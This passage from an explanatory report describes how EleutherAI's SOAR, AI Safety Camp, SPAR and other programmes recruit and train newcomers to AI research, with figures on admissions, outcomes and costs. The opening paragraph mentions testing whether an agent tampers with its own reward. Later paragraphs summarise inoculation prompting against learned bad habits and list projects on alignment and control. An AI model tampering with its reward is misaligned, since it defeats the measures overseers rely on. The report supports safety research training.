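Other researchers later built much of what the team had planned. *Craftium* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) presented a system based on the same game engine, by then renamed Luanti, that supports both Gymnasium and multiple agents. The three researchers worked at a university and a research centre in the Basque Country, and Malagón had a doctoral grant. One of their examples also trains an agent to chop down trees. Others involve fighting, exploring and surviving in dungeons, but none tests whether an agent will tamper with its own reward.

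## How do later collectives and programmes bring newcomers in?

By late 2026, EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff, who worked with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Its server had a little over 200 active members a month. Anyone can still join, but EleutherAI runs the server for "researchers and research-level discussion", so it asks learners to mostly observe. This probably keeps the discussion useful for the researchers, but the early volunteers learned most of what they knew by working on projects, which newcomers can't do by observing. Since 2025, EleutherAI has offered beginners a separate way in each summer.

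### The Summer of Open AI Research

The Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR) is a five-week online programme in which people with little research experience work on a project under an experienced researcher. It has no connection with the company OpenAI. EleutherAI traces the idea to a conversation in its server's off-topic channel. Members had noticed that many newcomers with no research experience were offering to help, and that EleutherAI had no way of getting them started. The members organised the first edition for August 2025 at short notice and without a budget. Researchers from EleutherAI, the AI company Cohere, the AI safety group Apart and other organisations supplied 12 projects.

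The organisers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500 in two weeks. They accepted 142 people, at most 28% of applicants. Two of the twelve projects stopped after the first week, and 99 participants (70%) were still active at the end. If the two abandoned projects were of average size and their members did not join others, they account for more than half of the 43 dropouts, and only about one person in six left the other ten projects. This is a good result for unpaid work, but the programme lasted only five weeks, and EleutherAI's earlier volunteers had often drifted away over months. EleutherAI expected to keep fewer people the next year.

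Some participants continued their projects for months afterwards. Conference workshops accepted at least four of the resulting papers, and most of the participants involved had not published before. The four papers have 27 authors in total, some of whom were probably mentors, so fewer than one in five of the people admitted to the programme had an accepted paper when EleutherAI drew up its list of papers. More papers were under review.

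Only one of the four papers has much to do with safety. It describes a guardrail meant to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. The others are about continuing a piece of piano music, compressing audio for language models, and the difficulty models have with spatial relations in pictures. SOAR gave these participants research experience, but mostly not in alignment.

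One participant, Charles R. W., did move into alignment soon afterwards. He had worked on automated interpretability, and he became a fellow at MATS, a competitive ten-week research programme where fellows work on AI alignment, security or governance with mentors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month and covers their housing and meals. Charles thought that without SOAR he would have looked like a "physicist bandwagoning to AI". He already had a strong background in mathematics, so SOAR seems to have helped him prove his interest more than it taught him the basics. His is the only one of the five testimonials that mentions a later position in alignment, and EleutherAI chose which testimonials to publish.

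For 2026, EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* lists 16 projects with room for at most 71 people, half as many as EleutherAI accepted the year before. The average team shrank from about 12 people to four or five at most. EleutherAI has admitted to unspecified "rookie mistakes" in the first edition, and overly large teams may have been one of them. Nine of the projects are in interpretability, three in safety and four in applications. Four of the 16 are about astronomy, and one researcher, Mike Smith, was a mentor on all four, so what a participant can work on depends a good deal on who offers to mentor.

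One of the safety projects was about inoculation prompting, which is meant to stop a model from picking up bad habits during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). *Inoculation Prompting* describes how the trainer adds a short instruction asking for the bad habit to the training examples, then leaves the instruction out when testing the model. The model shows the habit much less than one trained on the same examples without the instruction. In a toy experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English.

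Some instructions work better than others, but fine-tuning a model with each one to compare them takes a lot of compute. The SOAR team, under Avyukth Nilajagi, wanted to rank them beforehand using less compute. It planned to measure how each instruction shifted a model's preferences between contrasting kinds of behaviour, and to find the few underlying directions that explained most of the shifts. It would then check whether an instruction's score along those directions predicted how well it worked after fine-tuning.

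The project had places for one to four people at 20 to 25 hours a week, 100 to 125 hours in all. Applicants needed strong Python, experience with language models, some linear algebra and statistics, and the ability to work independently and read research code. They would produce a technical report and a reusable framework, and a workshop paper if the method worked across different settings. EleutherAI now lists a paper from the project, *Scalable Search Heuristics for Inoculation Prompting*, by Nilajagi and three co-authors, at a NeurIPS 2026 workshop. That was quick, but the team had a head start because the project continued exploratory work done that spring in SPAR, another mentored programme. The other two 2026 papers EleutherAI lists are about astronomy.

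Some projects asked for less. One, which studied whether models reach right answers for the wrong reasons, had places for up to ten people at six hours a week. Applicants needed Python, basic machine learning and data analysis, and some familiarity with standard tools such as PyTorch or Hugging Face. SOAR is for people who are new to research, but almost every project expected some programming in Python and some familiarity with AI models.

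### Other open collectives

CarperAI, which Louis Castricato built out of EleutherAI, had about three volunteers for every full-time employee in early 2023, whereas EleutherAI now has slightly more staff than regular volunteers. Castricato had begun to feel limited by a single Discord channel, according to EleutherAI, and he gave CarperAI the single purpose of spreading reinforcement learning from human feedback. It released two major software libraries in its first eight months. Volunteers there had less say over the goal than those who started projects on EleutherAI's server, but they could count on colleagues who were paid to finish the work.

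Other collectives of the time were harder for outsiders to observe. In 2022, Phang and colleagues compared EleutherAI with three of them. BigScience was invitation-only. LAION, best known for its open datasets of captioned images, had a public Discord server but did much of its research on a private one before sharing it. ML Collective concentrated on training researchers and putting them in touch with one another. Phang and colleagues found little or no work on technical alignment in any of the three. They were members of EleutherAI and had an interest in making it look unusual, but the differences in access are matters of fact that the other groups could easily have disputed.

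A later Discord server was open to complete beginners. Its founder wanted to help people do mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the step-by-step computations inside a neural network. As the founder explained in *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects*, many people with this interest had failed to get into AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, partly because too few people had proposed projects. One interpretability project at the camp was the first choice of 46 applicants. On the new server, anyone could propose a project and recruit a team, and more experienced researchers would offer guidance. The founder led the first project.

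A reader asked why these people did not use EleutherAI's server, which was open to everyone, had active interpretability channels and, by that reader's count, had more than 22,000 members. The new server's founder replied that EleutherAI's was not intended for small projects and was "not the place to ask for technical support or beginner questions". The founder would have counted the new server a success if it led to a few projects that would not otherwise have happened, even if it then died out.

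### AI Safety Camp and SPAR

AI Safety Camp and SPAR are both part-time, three-month online programmes that concentrate on the risks of AI. They differ mainly in who leads the projects. AI Safety Camp invites anyone with an idea and some research experience to apply as a project lead. The organisers help turn the idea into a plan, and the lead then chooses a team from the applicants. The camp can therefore run many projects without finding a senior researcher for each, though a beginner may learn from someone only slightly more experienced. It had 27 projects in early 2026, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, and some of them were campaigns to slow down or stop AI development.

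In the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities lead the projects. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, about 58 of them on alignment, testing and control of AI systems. It looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student.

| | Who may join | Who chooses the project | Mentoring | Evidence of outcomes |
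|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's server | Anyone, but learners should mainly observe | Staff and members | None promised | Papers and individual careers |
| SOAR | Anyone may apply; most projects need Python | Mentors | An experienced researcher for five weeks | Completion figures and a list of papers |
| Mechanistic interpretability Discord | Anyone | Members | Informal guidance | None beyond the founder's hopes |
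| AI Safety Camp | Applicants whom a project lead selects | Project leads | Weekly meetings with the team | A commissioned study that tracked 101 participants |
| SPAR | Applicants whom a mentor selects; no research experience required | Mentors | Two to ten hours a week from each mentor | Acceptance rates and examples of success |

AI Safety Camp has the best evidence of what happened to its participants afterwards. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* followed 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. Arb found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published on either since, not counting their camp project or anything that grew from it. It then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might well have moved into safety anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9%, whose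 careers the camp had plausibly changed.

Arb also surveyed participants from every camp. Four of the 24 who replied, about 17%, thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, and if the camp was not pivotal for any of the non-respondents, the rate would be only four in 249, or 1.6%. Arb settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. This seems reasonable as a best guess but too narrow as a range. Eight cases out of 101 are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, and that interval doesn't account for possible errors in Arb's judgment of who would have changed careers without the camp.

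The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and AI Safety Camp counts two of Arb's founders among its former participants. Arb gives one of them, Gavin Leech, as an example of a typical researcher the camp produced. These ties are a reason for caution, but Arb explained how it arrived at each figure and reported the low estimate as well as the high ones, so its study is more useful than a list of successes.

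Some individual cases are strong. Alex Mallen, whom Arb considered the most influential of the eight, had gone on to work at EleutherAI, and Fabien Roger had joined Redwood Research. A researcher at Apollo Research, commenting on *Funding Case AI Safety Camp*, wrote that the sixth camp "was what got me into the field" and that no other formal programme could have replaced it.

Arb divided a proposed annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000 by the five to ten new researchers it expected from every 100 participants. This gave a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. For comparison, a one-year training grant from the Long-Term Future Fund cost about $53,000, and not every recipient would have become a safety researcher. Arb did not count the participants' own time. At ten hours a week for 13 weeks, as the camp expected in 2026, 100 people would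 put in 13,000 hours, or 1,300 to 2,600 hours per new researcher. A large part of that time would come from people who do not end up in the field, though they may still have learned something useful.

The camp's organisers understand the link between pay and commitment that had caused EleutherAI so much trouble. When raising money for the eleventh edition, they described stipends as a "commitment device" that would let young researchers do without side jobs. They would have paid $1,000 to each team member who needed it only if they raised $300,000. They could run 25 projects without stipends for $40,000.

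AI Safety Camp also says its alumni have taken 43 jobs in AI safety and started ten organisations. A longer list of positions includes three jobs at Conjecture, one at EleutherAI and one at OpenAI. The organisers consider jobs like the one at OpenAI harmful on balance, so they would not count every position on the list as a success. Projects that began at the camp later received about $1.4 million in grants, but two of them received roughly two-thirds of the money, so a typical participant should expect much less than the total suggests.

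SPAR has published more about getting in than about what happens later. In its autumn 2025 round, it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR recommends applying to many projects, which is sensible because mentors judge each application separately. But the benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest, since people who apply to more projects may also be better qualified or more determined.

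According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, most projects lead to papers or preprints with participants as co-authors. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing large-scale suffering, wrote in its *Summer Update 2026* that it had led three SPAR projects with 15 participants and expected publications from all three. But a paper does not show whether its junior authors stayed in alignment. SPAR mentions former participants who found jobs in AI safety but gives no number, so nobody can compare its results with Arb's 5–10%.

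Those three projects averaged five participants each. A mentor who gave a team of that size the minimum two hours a week would have 24 minutes per person. That is still more attention than newcomers are guaranteed on EleutherAI's server, and the mentor can meet the whole team at once, but participants would have to learn a good deal from one another.

### Beginners' tasks and AI assistants

Many early volunteers helped by doing chores. Laurence Golding, for example, scraped data, and Janko Prester wrote JavaScript. AI coding assistants can now do much of this work, and some programmes expect newcomers to know how to use them. A 2026 SOAR project, which tested interpretability methods on scientific questions, required participants to be comfortable using AI assistants "to produce high-quality work". LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week AI safety research programme, lists an interest in "augmented/automated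 research skills" as a reason to apply for its winter 2027 round.

The chores have not disappeared. SOAR's 2026 participants were to label models' answers, clean recordings of singing and write mock tools for testing AI agents. An assistant may help someone with little programming experience do this work much sooner. But Golding could learn how a project worked while he spent a month on its data, and the project needed him for that month. If an assistant can do the same job in an afternoon, a beginner may have to contribute by checking the result, which is hard without the experience the chore used to provide.
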